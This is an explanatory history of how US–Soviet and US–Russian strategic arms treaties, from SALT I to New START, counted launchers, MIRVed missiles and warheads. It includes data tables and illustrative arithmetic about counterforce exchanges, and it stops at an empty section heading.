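# Counting rules and parity metrics in US–Soviet strategic arms control

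## The two forces and the treaties that counted them

From 1969 to the early 1990s the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on the nuclear weapons that each could fire at the other's homeland. The negotiations began as the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) and resumed in the 1980s as the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START). Russia took over the Soviet side after 1991, and the last treaty in the line lapsed in February 2026. For most of those years both governments said they wanted parity, a rough equality of strategic forces. Agreeing on how to measure parity was harder, because the two countries had built very different forces. Negotiators had to agree on what to count before they could argue about how many each side might keep. Such an agreement is called a counting rule. It sets which objects count toward a treaty limit, and for how much, regardless of what those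 objects actually carry.

### The weapons

Three kinds of weapon counted as strategic: intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) and heavy bombers. An ICBM's engines burn for the first few minutes of flight, and it coasts the rest of the way through space. *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, the American Presidency Project's text of the 1979 SALT II treaty, defines an ICBM as a land-based ballistic missile that can fly farther than 5,500 kilometres, the shortest distance between the continental United States and the continental Soviet Union. An SLBM flies the same way but is launched from a vertical tube in a submarine's hull. For heavy bombers, the treaty mostly listed aircraft by name, the B-52 and B-1 on the American side and the Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev on the Soviet one, and it included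 any later type that could do the same job as well or better. Each of these missiles and bombers is a strategic delivery vehicle. A launcher holds and fires one missile, so a submarine with sixteen missile tubes has sixteen launchers.

American planners called the combination of land-, sea- and air-based nuclear forces the triad. Harold Brown, President Carter's Secretary of Defense, explained in the Department of Defense's *Annual Report Fiscal Year 1981* (1980) that an enemy might neutralise one leg but would find it far harder to neutralise all three at once, and that the United States would have time to repair whichever leg was exposed. The Soviet Union had the same three legs but weighted them very differently.

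A ballistic missile's warhead, the part that explodes, rides inside a reentry vehicle, a shell that protects it from heat as it falls back through the atmosphere. The first long-range missiles carried one warhead each. In the 1970s both countries fitted many of theirs with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs. A small final stage, the post-boost vehicle, adjusts its course between releases to send each warhead toward a separate target. According to *Negotiating Primacy* (Cameron 2025), the United States deployed MIRVs on land in 1970 and at sea in 1971. The Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVed ICBM in 1974 but had more trouble with its submarine missiles, which did not carry MIRVs until late in the decade. By 1980 it had more than 200 of the very large missiles that Americans called SS-18s, most with eight or ten warheads.

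Most ICBMs of the period sat in silos, vertical shafts in the ground hardened with concrete and steel so that the missile inside could survive anything short of a very close explosion. But a silo could not move, and the other side knew where it was. Silos were therefore the natural target of a counterforce attack, which is aimed at the enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities.

MIRVs made such an attack more advantageous. When every missile carried a single warhead, an attacker had to use at least one missile for each silo destroyed and so gained nothing from the exchange. If each missile carries ten accurate warheads and the plan allots two to each silo, one missile can threaten five silos. Submarines on patrol are largely safe because the attacker cannot find them, and bombers are safe if they take off in time. The United States kept about 30 percent of its bombers and tankers on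 ground alert so that they could take off quickly. By Brown's account, the Soviet Union kept no comparable peacetime alert for its bombers.

### Checking by satellite

The SALT agreements gave neither side a right to inspect the other's bases. Each relied on national technical means, the diplomatic name for satellites, radars and other sensors that work without anyone entering the other country. Photo-reconnaissance satellites did much of the monitoring. The Aerospace Corporation's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* contains the text and official American history of the SALT II promises that made this workable. Neither side would interfere with the other's sensors or use deliberate concealment to defeat them. One common understanding also prohibited shelters over silos where these would hamper observation.

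Missile tests supplied a second stream of evidence. A missile under test radios performance data, called telemetry, to its engineers, and the other side can intercept it. SALT II allowed both countries to encrypt telemetry except where encryption would impede verification, which left much room for dispute. In 1984 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of violating this restriction.

Satellites can photograph silos, submarines in port and bombers on airfields, but they cannot show how many warheads a missile carries. SALT II therefore used a type rule, which counted every missile of a type as MIRVed once any missile of that type had been flight-tested with MIRVs. START I added on-site inspection in 1991, and New START kept a simpler, cheaper version.

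With SALT II, the two governments also signed a memorandum that listed how many weapons each had in every limited category, and they agreed to keep it up to date. The figures were meant to ensure that both sides classified weapons the same way. The United States did not rely on the Soviet figures to check compliance.

### Two forces that did not match

The Federation of American Scientists (1979) reproduces that memorandum and each side's declarations from the day of signature, 18 June 1979. These documents supply the launcher and bomber numbers below, and the totals are their sums. The warhead and throw-weight rows are American figures for 1980 from Brown's report. Throw-weight is the weight a missile can deliver toward its targets, including warheads, the stage that releases them and any decoys. Cameron gives the percentages for ICBMs and SLBMs, also from Brown, and the bomber row is the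 remainder.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| – with MIRVed missiles | 550 | 608 |
| SLBM launchers | 656 | 950 |
| – with MIRVed missiles | 496 | 144 |
| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 |
| All delivery vehicles | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| Strategic warheads and bombs | about 9,200 | about 6,000 |
| – share on ICBMs | 24% | 75% |
| – share on SLBMs | 50% | 20% |
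| – share on bombers | about 26% | about 5% |
| Missile throw-weight (million lb) | 7.2 | 11.8 |

The Soviet Union had more missiles, and they could lift more. The United States had more bombers and about 50 percent more warheads. The two sides differed even more in where they kept their warheads. Three quarters of Soviet warheads were on land, most of them in silos whose positions the United States knew, while half of American warheads were on submarines. An attack that destroyed every ICBM on one side would therefore have eliminated 75 percent of the Soviet Union's strategic warheads or 24 percent of the United States'. Cameron attributes the Soviet reliance on silos to geography, technology and bureaucratic habit.

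The American bomber total includes around 220 B-52s in deep storage, and only 348 aircraft were operational. The Soviet warhead total is an American estimate of how many warheads the deployed missiles and bombers could carry, because the United States could not count those on board.

The figures also went out of date quickly. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the United States stopped adding strategic missiles in 1967, when it had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 SLBMs, and it declared the same numbers twelve years later. By then it had put MIRVs on more than a thousand of those missiles. Brown estimated that the Soviet warhead total rose from around 450 in 1965 to more than 6,000 at the start of 1980, with about 1,000 of that increase in the final year. Launcher counts alone would not have shown most of these changes.

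### The agreements

The main agreements run from 1972 to 2010. Unless the table gives separate figures, the ceilings applied equally to each side.

| Agreement | Date | Headline ceilings | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Agreement (SALT I) | May 1972 | Freeze on ICBM and SLBM launchers; at most 710 American and 950 Soviet submarine launchers | Five-year term ran out in October 1977, with SALT II unfinished |
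| Vladivostok accord | November 1974 | 2,400 delivery vehicles, of which 1,320 MIRVed | Became the framework for SALT II |
| SALT II | June 1979 | 2,400 delivery vehicles, falling to 2,250; sublimits of 1,320, 1,200 and 820 on MIRVed systems | Signed, never ratified; Reagan abandoned its limits in May 1986 |
| START I | July 1991 | 1,600 delivery vehicles; 6,000 attributed warheads, of which 4,900 on ballistic missiles | Expired December 2009 after 15 years in force |
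| START II | 1993 | No MIRVed ICBMs and no heavy ICBMs | Never in force |
| Moscow Treaty | 2002 | 1,700–2,200 deployed strategic warheads | Gave way to New START in February 2011 |
| New START | April 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not | Lapsed 5 February 2026 |

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I (Interim Agreement)* (2022) describes the 1972 agreement as a five-year freeze meant to hold while the two sides worked out a fuller treaty. A protocol, available online from Pitt County Schools in North Carolina, sets its submarine ceilings. The freeze did not cover bombers or limit MIRVs. In November 1974, President Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed at Vladivostok on an outline for the fuller treaty, with equal totals for both countries. President Carter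 and Brezhnev signed that treaty, SALT II, in Vienna in June 1979.

SALT II met considerable resistance in the Senate, and in January 1980 Carter asked the senators to put off their debate because the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan. Both governments then said that they would observe the limits as long as the other did. President Reagan, who did not want to ratify the treaty, kept to that understanding until May 1986. Even afterwards, neither side went far over the limits. NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)* records that at the end of 1989 the United States was 61 over the 1,320 sublimit, while the Soviet Union was within all the sublimits but above the overall ceiling of 2,250. The two governments disagreed about the Soviet total, even though delivery vehicles were the easiest part of the arsenals to see. In July 1990 the Soviet Defence Ministry put it at 2,484, and Washington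 claimed that it was 2,580.

The ceilings in the table are poor evidence of how fast the arsenals shrank because the unit changes from launchers in 1972 to delivery vehicles in 1974 and then to warheads. The warhead limits also used different counting rules. START I's limit of 6,000 applied to attributed warheads, the number the treaty assigned to a missile or bomber, which might differ from the number on board. *The New START Treaty* (Woolf 2016) explains that New START's limit of 1,550 applied to the actual warheads on deployed missiles plus one for each deployed bomber. The arsenals still clearly shrank, as Woolf puts each side's strategic force at more than 10,000 warheads before START I took effect.

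START I also set sublimits that the later treaties dropped, including 1,540 warheads on heavy ICBMs, 1,100 on mobile ICBMs and 3,600 metric tons of throw-weight. Woolf attributes them partly to an American wish to cut the Soviet weapons that Washington thought most destabilising. START II would have gone further in the same direction, but President Putin renounced it after the United States withdrew in 2002 from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences.

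The two countries extended New START, the last of these treaties, for five years in 2021. Russia halted inspections and data exchanges in 2023, as Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) recounts, though both governments said they were still keeping to its numerical limits. Putin offered in September 2025 to prolong the limits. President Trump declined, calling New START a badly negotiated deal, according to the Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). Two days after the treaty expired, the arms control analysts Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Nothing firmer seems to have followed. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington wanted a better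 agreement that included China, and that the two countries were holding no talks on the subject.

### The problem of the unit

A limit on two unlike forces needs a unit that each side can observe, or reliably infer, from outside the other's borders. The unit must also be defined closely enough that neither side can escape the limit by relabelling a weapon, and both governments must accept the totals it produces. This last condition is hard to meet because the choice of unit can change which side is ahead. In 1980 the Soviet Union led by about 220 delivery vehicles, and its missile force had more than 60 percent more throw-weight, while the United States led by some 3,200 warheads and had well over three times as many bombers. The units that are easiest to see are also not the ones that best describe what a force could do, since a photograph of a silo lid looks much the same whether the missile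 underneath carries one warhead or ten. In 1972 the negotiators chose the launcher, which was the easiest object for satellites to count.

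## Launchers as the unit of account

American officials had settled on the launcher before the Soviet Union agreed to hold talks. According to an account of the period in the National Security Archive, their proposal covered launchers rather than missiles to simplify verification, which would rely as far as possible on national means.

### What a satellite could count

Launchers are easier to count than missiles. A silo is a large construction project that is hard to hide, and a missile submarine is built in a shipyard and has to return to port. A missile leaves its factory in a closed container, and after that it could be anywhere. *The Fateful Illusions of SALT II*, an article attacking that treaty, says that the Soviet Union often moved missiles out at night and in irregular batches, that thick cloud frequently covered its four main missile works, and that satellites could not see through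 the factory roofs.

According to *The Verification Issue*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, the SALT treaties counted launchers because counting warheads would have required on-site inspection, which Moscow refused.

Mark Lowenthal of the Congressional Research Service wrote in *The START Proposal* (1982) that the choice of launchers reflected monitoring limits only "in part". The two sides discussed limiting MIRVs but could not agree on which activity to restrict. According to the American account in the *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which the office of Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, prepared for the Moscow summit, Washington wanted to limit testing and deployment. Moscow wanted to limit production and deployment, but would not accept the inspections needed to check production. The United States was also well ahead in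 warheads in 1972, so a launcher count did not limit its main advantage.

### The Interim Agreement as a ledger

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement on 26 May 1972. Article I, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972), only forbids the two countries to start building additional fixed land-based ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. Each could finish the launchers it already had under construction. The limits of 1,054 American silos and 1,618 Soviet ones, given in summaries such as the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, do not appear in the agreement. The figure of 1,618 was an American estimate of Soviet silos, finished and unfinished, as the history in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) shows. The Soviet Union supplied no figure of its own in the agreement.

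The negotiators did specify numbers for submarines in a protocol. The table lists these alongside the silo counts and the totals that both governments declared when they signed SALT II seven years later.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers at the freeze | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine tubes allowed without a trade | 656 | 740 |
| Ceiling on submarine tubes | 710 | 950 |
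| Ceiling on modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |
| Older launchers to give up to reach the tube ceiling | 54 | 210 |
| ICBM launchers declared in June 1979 | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Submarine tubes declared in June 1979 | 656 | 950 |

The Department of Defense's *SALT II*, a chapter of its official history, gives the American ceiling as 744 tubes. This looks like a mistake, because the protocol sets it at 710, which is also the sum of 656 tubes and the 54 older American ICBM launchers.

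To exceed its starting level of submarine tubes, a country had to retire one old launcher for each new tube, either an ICBM launcher of a type deployed before 1964 or a tube on an older submarine. The United States never used this right. Its submarines carried sixteen missiles each, so in practice it could have added three boats with 48 tubes by giving up its Titan missiles, but it had no new submarine ready to build. The Soviet Union used the right in full. Between 1972 and 1979 it gained 210 tubes and lost about 220 ICBM launchers, so its combined total stayed almost unchanged at roughly 2,350. The exchange rule worked as its drafters intended, although it let the Soviet Union replace old missiles in vulnerable launchers with new ones at sea.

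This kind of trade works only if the old launcher is actually dismantled. Under an agreed statement, dismantling had to begin when the replacement submarine started its sea trials. The two sides left the details to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that handled compliance questions. According to Lowenthal, crews removed a silo's cables, cut its power, blew it up and filled the hole with dirt. For a submarine, they could cut out the section with the missile tubes and weld the rest of the hull together.

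The Soviet Union fell behind in dismantling its old launchers. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a critical review of a State Department report on compliance, recounts that the Soviets should have dismantled 51 launchers by 1976 and were late with 41. Soviet officials admitted the delay before the Americans raised it, and agreed to send no more missile submarines on sea trials until they had caught up. In October 1976, the CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* counted 67 launchers due for destruction, of which at least 39 were completely dismantled and another 20 were nearly finished. The State Department concluded that none of the retired launchers could fire a missile or return to service quickly.

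### Light silos and heavy silos

A freeze on the number of silos alone would have let the Soviet Union put its largest missile in all of them. Article II therefore barred both countries from converting launchers for light ICBMs, or for types deployed before 1964, into launchers for modern heavy ICBMs. The United States was concerned about the SS-9, then the largest Soviet missile. According to the Heritage Foundation, the rule limited the Soviet Union to 313 heavy missiles.

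The two delegations never agreed on what "heavy" meant. On the day of signature, the Americans declared that they would treat any ICBM significantly larger in volume than the biggest existing light one as heavy. The Soviet side did not accept this. Both sides did agree not to increase the dimensions of their silos significantly, and they defined a significant increase as more than 10 to 15 percent.

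The 15 percent limit on enlarging silos left open whether it applied to depth, diameter or both. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume grows in proportion to its depth and to the square of its diameter. Making it 15 percent deeper adds 15 percent to the volume, making it 15 percent wider adds 32 percent (1.15 × 1.15 = 1.32), and doing both adds 52 percent. Paul Nitze, a member of the American negotiating team, maintained that the limit allowed a 15 percent increase in one dimension or some combination of the two, but not 15 percent in both.

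In early 1975 the United States found that the Soviet Union was replacing the SS-11, a light missile of about 69 cubic metres, with the SS-19, of about 100. American intelligence did not find that the silos had grown beyond the limit. The State Department concluded that the SS-19 broke no provision of the agreement, because the American definition of a heavy missile bound only the United States. The United States had tried to limit the size of missiles by limiting the size of silos, but Soviet designers had fitted a much larger missile into nearly the same silo. SALT II clarified the limit by capping the increase in a silo's volume at 32 percent, the figure for a silo 15 percent wider and no deeper. It also defined heavy missiles by weight, a measure that became important in later arguments over throw-weight.

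### What the launcher count left out

Kissinger's staff expected critics to complain that the agreement ratified Soviet superiority, since it froze a Soviet lead in launchers. They answered that the United States was giving up nothing it had planned to build. It had no programme to build more silos, and its next submarine was not due until the 1980s, or 1978 at the earliest with maximum effort. The Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have had more than 1,000 modern tubes within five years. Although the notes were written to sell the agreement to Congress, Kissinger's staff conceded in them that the Soviet Union might not have intended to build more ICBMs anyway.

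The launcher count did not capture the largest American programme, which was to fit MIRVs to part of the force of Minuteman missiles, the main American ICBM. This would raise the force's warheads from about 1,100 to about 2,100 without adding silos. Bombers were also left out. The notes list about 450 American B-52s against some 190 Soviet heavy bombers, and around 280 of the B-52s were to carry up to 20 short-range missiles each, or as many as 5,600 in total. The Soviet delegation had refused to count bombers unless the count also included American aircraft based in Europe that could reach Soviet territory. It also argued that British and French submarines should count towards the American total, a claim the United States rejected.

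The Soviet Union used its freedom to modernise by replacing older ICBMs with MIRVed ones. In the later 1970s its warhead total climbed quickly while its launcher total stood still, the reverse of what the launcher count had favoured in 1972. Edward Rowny, the army general who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the SALT II talks, concluded by the end of 1978 that the negotiators were counting the wrong thing. "Launchers don't kill," he said in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*. Congress had already objected to unequal launcher totals in the Jackson amendment of 1972.

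Counting launchers also left out stored missiles. The newer Soviet SS-17 and SS-18 used a cold launch, in which compressed gas pushes the missile out of the silo before its engine ignites. This leaves the silo largely intact, so a crew could in principle load a second missile. *Alarming Soviet Developments*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes a December 1978 warning from a House Armed Services Committee panel that reloading would take "only a matter of hours". Lowenthal reported in 1982 that American intelligence agencies still disagreed about how fast the Soviet Union could do it, especially in wartime. If reloading were quick, a silo counted as one launcher could fire two or more missiles. SALT II banned rapid-reload systems and the storage of extra missiles at launch sites, and treated one missile per launcher as the norm.

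Mobile missiles were harder to handle in a system based on counting silos. The Americans wanted to ban land-mobile ICBMs because limits on them would be difficult to verify. The Soviet delegation replied that a freeze should not cover weapons that neither side had. Six days before the signing, the United States withdrew its proposal and declared that it would regard any deployment of mobile ICBMs as inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

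Even silos could be hard to classify. In 1973 American satellites spotted about 150 new silos at Soviet missile fields, with the same cylindrical shape and blow-away doors as missile silos. The Soviet Union said they were launch control posts, but the United States did not accept this and close the matter until early 1977.

### Equal launchers, unequal forces

Suppose countries A and B each have 1,000 silos and no submarines or bombers. A's missiles carry one warhead each and B's carry ten. The countries are equal by launcher count, but B has 10,000 warheads and A has 1,000.

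Suppose each warhead has a probability *p* of 80 percent of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If the warheads succeed or fail independently, *n* warheads destroy a silo with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so two warheads have a 96 percent chance. B can aim two warheads at every one of A's silos by launching 200 missiles. On average, this destroys 960 silos and leaves A with 40 warheads, while B still has 800 missiles and 8,000 warheads.

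If A strikes first, its best plan is to send one warhead to each silo. This destroys about 800 silos and leaves A with no warheads, while B still has 200 missiles carrying 2,000 warheads. So B gains a great deal from striking first, but A loses even if it strikes first.

Accuracy changes the result as much as the number of warheads does. If each warhead's chance of destroying a silo falls to 30 percent, B's attack with 200 missiles destroys only 51 percent of A's silos. B can compensate by sending six warheads to each silo, which uses 600 missiles and destroys about 88 percent. A cannot compensate because it has no spare warheads. A launcher count would not reflect these differences.

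Neither real force was as lopsided as this, and submarines at sea would have survived on both sides. But the Soviet land force did move toward B's position. By American estimates for 1980, Soviet ICBMs carried about 4,500 warheads, roughly twice as many as American ICBMs did.

### How SALT II defined a launcher

SALT II kept the launcher as its basic unit for missiles and defined it more tightly. In the text from the American Presidency Project, if a launcher has been developed and tested for launching ICBMs, or contains or fires one, it and every other launcher of its type count as ICBM launchers. The negotiators applied the same reasoning to MIRVs, which brought warheads into the accounting for the first time, though only indirectly.

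The limits covered launchers in storage or under repair as well as working ones. They exempted test and training launchers, along with 177 old American Atlas and Titan I launchers that were already partly dismantled. All other launchers counted until their owner destroyed them by the agreed procedures. START I kept much of this approach, with some odd results. According to the State Department's *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*, empty silos for the retired Peacekeeper ICBM still counted as deployed launchers, as did 96 tubes on four converted submarines that could no longer hold a ballistic missile.

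The definition also needed a minimum range to separate intercontinental missiles from shorter-range ones. The 1972 agreement described that range only in words, and SALT II set it at 5,500 kilometres.

The Soviet SS-20 was a mobile missile with less than intercontinental range, but it used the first two stages of the SS-16, an intercontinental missile. The Heritage Foundation warned that a third stage or a lighter payload could give the SS-20 intercontinental range. SALT II therefore barred both countries from converting launchers for shorter-range missiles into ICBM launchers. The Soviet Union also promised not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16, and not to produce its third stage.

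## Attributing warheads to missiles by type

Analysts could often tell from a satellite photograph of a silo what type of missile belonged there, but not how many warheads it carried. While the Soviet Union refused on-site inspection, each side needed another way to settle that number.

Each side could learn how many warheads a type of missile might carry by watching the other's flight tests. No government was likely to rely on a multiple-warhead missile that it had never flown. The other side's radars, ships and listening posts could follow the separate reentry vehicles on their way down, and the missile's radio signals gave evidence of the manoeuvres that released them. Once a type had flown with several warheads, the other side could assume that any missile of that type might carry as many. Satellites could count launchers, so the negotiators then had only to tie each type of missile to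 a type of launcher.

### From a flight test to a count

Under SALT II, a missile type counts as MIRVed if its owner has flight-tested it with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles, even if the owner has also flown it with one. The provision for single-warhead tests mattered because the Soviet Union had flown single-warhead versions of all four of its MIRVed types, the land-based SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 and the submarine-launched SS-N-18. For launchers, the rule is that after a test with a MIRVed missile, "all launchers of that type shall be considered to have been developed and tested" for such missiles. The same applies if a launcher of that type has merely contained a MIRVed missile. Only test and training launchers are exempt from the count.

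The drafters also had to define "independently targetable." Under the treaty, warheads met the definition if a device on the missile or on the reentry vehicles could steer them to separate aim points along unrelated paths. Some older missiles carried several warheads that fell together around one target, and these missiles did not count as MIRVed.

Under these rules, the United States needed only to identify a silo's type and know the test record of the missile that went with it, and no longer had to find out what was in a particular silo. The Soviet Union could not reduce its count by saying that some of its SS-18s carried a single large warhead, even if they did.

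### Two missile fields in Ukraine

The rule was hardest to apply at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, two missile fields in Ukraine. According to a declassified American estimate reproduced by The Black Vault, the fields had 120 launchers for the single-warhead SS-11 in October 1972, and the missiles might have been meant for targets in Europe. By 1976 the fields had 180 launchers, all of the kind that the Americans associated with the MIRVed SS-19, but some still held SS-11s instead of SS-19s.

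In September 1976 Fred Iklé, the head of the American arms control agency, described the problem to Kissinger in his *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*. The Soviet delegation in Geneva had just said it would count every SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 launcher toward the limit of 1,320, except at two missile fields that it wanted to treat as a special case. Iklé called this a major step because the Soviets had not previously accepted the American position on launchers in Geneva. He also admitted that American intelligence had no hard evidence on the mix of missiles at the two fields. The Soviet delegates said that more of the launchers there held single-warhead missiles than MIRVed ones.

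If they were right, the type rule would count more than 90 MIRVed missiles that the Soviet Union did not have. But an exception would have given the Americans a number they could not check. It would also have let the Soviet Union replace the remaining SS-11s with SS-19s without any change that a satellite could reliably detect.

The dispute reached Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko and President Carter. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Carter insisted that the limit on MIRVed ICBMs include all the launchers at both fields, because it was difficult to tell which held MIRVed missiles. The Soviet Union eventually accepted this, and an understanding attached to SALT II places every ICBM launcher in the two areas under the MIRV limits.

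The 180 launchers took up 22 percent of the treaty's limit of 820 MIRVed ICBM launchers. The concession did little to restrict Soviet deployments at first. The Soviet Union declared 608 such launchers in June 1979, so it could add 212 more. It could also put SS-19s in the silos that still held SS-11s without adding to its total, because the treaty already counted those silos as MIRVed.

### Ceilings inside ceilings

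SALT II set three nested ceilings on MIRVed forces. The broadest limited the combined total of MIRVed ICBM launchers, MIRVed SLBM launchers, and heavy bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles to 1,320. Of these, no more than 1,200 could be missile launchers, and of those, no more than 820 could be for ICBMs. The first two ceilings also covered ballistic missiles launched from aircraft, though neither side had deployed any.

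The two sides bargained over the limits on MIRVed missiles. Cyrus Vance, Carter's Secretary of State, wanted no more than 800 MIRVed ICBMs. In a conversation recorded by the State Department, Gromyko linked his answer to demands that Washington drop the question of Soviet heavy missiles and that each bomber with cruise missiles count as one MIRVed unit. The two sides settled on 820. For all MIRVed missiles, Carter proposed 1,200 and the Soviets 1,250, and the treaty uses Carter's figure.

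Each government could choose its own mix within the ceilings. A country that built all 820 MIRVed ICBM launchers could also have 380 MIRVed submarine launchers and 120 cruise-missile bombers. If it wanted 150 such bombers, it had to give up 30 MIRVed missile launchers. In June 1979, the United States declared 1,046 MIRVed missile launchers and the Soviet Union declared 752, so both could still add more. The United States was closer to the limit of 1,200 on all MIRVed missile launchers, while the Soviet Union was closer to the limit of 820 on MIRVed ICBM launchers.

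A ceiling on launchers did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. To close this gap, SALT II froze each existing ICBM type at the largest number of reentry vehicles with which its owner had flight-tested it by 1 May 1979. The two governments listed the numbers in an agreed statement:

| Missile | Owner | Based | Most reentry vehicles in a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | United States | Silos | 7 |
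| Poseidon C-3 | United States | Submarines | 14 |
| Trident C-4 | United States | Submarines | 7 |
| SS-17 | Soviet Union | Silos | 4 |
| SS-18 | Soviet Union | Silos | 10 |
| SS-19 | Soviet Union | Silos | 6 |
| SS-N-18 | Soviet Union | Submarines | 7 |

Each side could also introduce one new type of light ICBM, with at most ten reentry vehicles. The limit for submarine missiles was fourteen, the highest number either side had tested.

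The drafters foresaw two ways around these caps. A country could prepare a missile to carry more warheads later by rehearsing extra releases in a test without dropping anything, so the treaty counted release manoeuvres whether or not a reentry vehicle came off. It could also fit smaller warheads to make room for more, so the treaty barred existing MIRVed ICBMs from carrying reentry vehicles lighter than the lightest already tested on that type.

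Critics of the treaty estimated warhead totals by multiplying the number of launchers by the warhead cap for each missile type. Phyllis Schlafly, a conservative activist, assumed that the Soviet Union would fill its allowance of 820 launchers with 308 SS-18s, carrying ten warheads each, and 512 SS-19s, carrying six each, for a total of 6,152 warheads. She counted 1,650 American warheads, three on each of 550 Minuteman IIIs. A Pentagon official confirmed to her that the treaty allowed about 6,000 Soviet warheads on MIRVed ICBMs.

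Her arithmetic is right, but she compared the largest force the treaty allowed the Soviet Union with the force the United States already had. The American ceiling was also 820 launchers, and the United States could have filled the remaining 270 with its new ten-warhead ICBM, for a total of 4,350 warheads. She also left out submarines, where the United States was far ahead. If all 496 American MIRVed submarine launchers had carried Poseidons with fourteen warheads each, they would have held 6,944 warheads. The 144 Soviet launchers could hold 1,008, at seven each.

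The figure of 6,944 is also an example of a tested maximum far above the actual load. By Harold Brown's estimates, the United States had about 4,600 warheads on all its submarines in 1980, including those on older missiles without MIRVs. The gap was proportionally wider for the Minuteman III, which the United States had tested with seven reentry vehicles but deployed with no more than three. At seven each, the 550 missiles would have counted for 3,850 warheads instead of 1,650. In the treaty, the United States promised not to test or deploy the missile with more than three. The Soviet Union could watch for further tests but could not look inside the silos, so the lower number for this missile rested partly on that promise.

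### Observable differences and encrypted tests

The silos at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk were a problem because they looked the same but held two kinds of missile. SALT II tried to prevent a repeat. If either side built or converted a launcher after the treaty took effect, a MIRVed launcher had to differ from a single-warhead one in its externally observable design. Submarines with MIRVed missiles also had to look different from those without them. The rule exempted construction and conversion programmes already under way at signing. The treaty never entered into force, so neither government was legally bound by it.

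Aircraft had to meet a more demanding standard, with differences that were "functionally related" as well as observable. A stripe of paint distinguishes two aircraft but doesn't show what either can do. A missing bomb bay does, because the other side can see that the aircraft cannot drop bombs from one. Silos offer fewer such clues because the feature that matters is inside the missile.

Test data were therefore essential, and telemetry was one of the main sources. Analysts used it to count release manoeuvres, estimate the weight of reentry vehicles and judge whether a modernised missile was a new type. Under SALT II, a missile counted as a new type if, among other criteria, it differed from the existing one by more than 5 percent in length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight.

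The Soviet Union encrypted part of its telemetry, and the two sides could not agree to ban the practice. SALT II barred encryption only where it impeded verification, and the text does not list the data that verification required. The Americans had a reason to avoid such a list, because it would have shown Soviet engineers which signals the United States could intercept and understand. The Soviets could maintain that whatever they encrypted had nothing to do with the treaty.

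When the Reagan administration accused Moscow in 1984 of breaking the rule on encrypting missile-test data, the two governments had no agreed standard for settling the matter. START I addressed this in 1991 by banning most encryption and requiring each side to hand over recordings of its missile tests.

### START I's declared numbers

START I limited warheads directly, allowing each side 6,000 attributed warheads, of which no more than 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, an American commentary hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, a "warhead" in this treaty is a unit of account, not a physical object. The negotiators called the physical object a reentry vehicle.

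For missile types already in service, the two governments listed the number of warheads attributed to each missile in a memorandum attached to the treaty. They had agreed on almost all of these numbers at the Washington summit of December 1987. Under these rules, the United States had 10,563 attributed warheads in September 1990 and the Soviet Union had 10,271. The Soviet Union had more warheads attributed to ballistic missiles, with 9,416 to the United States' 8,210.

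The Soviet Union had 308 SS-18 launchers, and START I attributed ten warheads to each missile, so the type counted as 3,080 warheads, a third of the Soviet missile total. Removing the missiles from 20 silos for maintenance would not have changed this count, because the treaty treated every deployed launcher as containing its missile. The count would also have stayed the same if some SS-18s had carried one large warhead. If 58 had, for example, the force would have held 250 × 10 + 58 = 2,558 warheads, 522 fewer than the treaty counted.

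The Soviet Union could lower its SS-18 warhead count mainly by destroying silos, and each silo destroyed reduced the count by ten. START I's separate limit on heavy missiles required it to halve the SS-18 force. By January 2005, Russia had 110 SS-18s with 1,100 attributed warheads, according to the State Department's *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2005).

The treaty counted missile types that did not yet exist in 1991 at the largest number of reentry vehicles released in their flight tests, including simulated releases. This rule alone would have let a country test a large missile with two warheads, have it counted at two, and keep the ability to add more. To limit this, the treaty set a minimum, known informally as the 40 percent rule. FAS's commentary illustrates it with a missile that has a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and whose lightest tested reentry vehicle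 weighs 100 kilograms. Forty percent of 1,100 is 440, or the weight of 4.4 reentry vehicles, so the missile must count for at least four warheads.

According to the commentary, modern missiles use roughly half of their throw-weight for reentry vehicles and the rest for fuel, guidance and the stage that releases the vehicles. Some Soviet designs were less efficient, so the negotiators chose 40 percent at Moscow's insistence to avoid crediting Soviet missiles with warheads they could not carry. The rule therefore made cheating less rewarding but did not remove the incentive, since an efficient missile might carry more than its minimum.

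### Downloading

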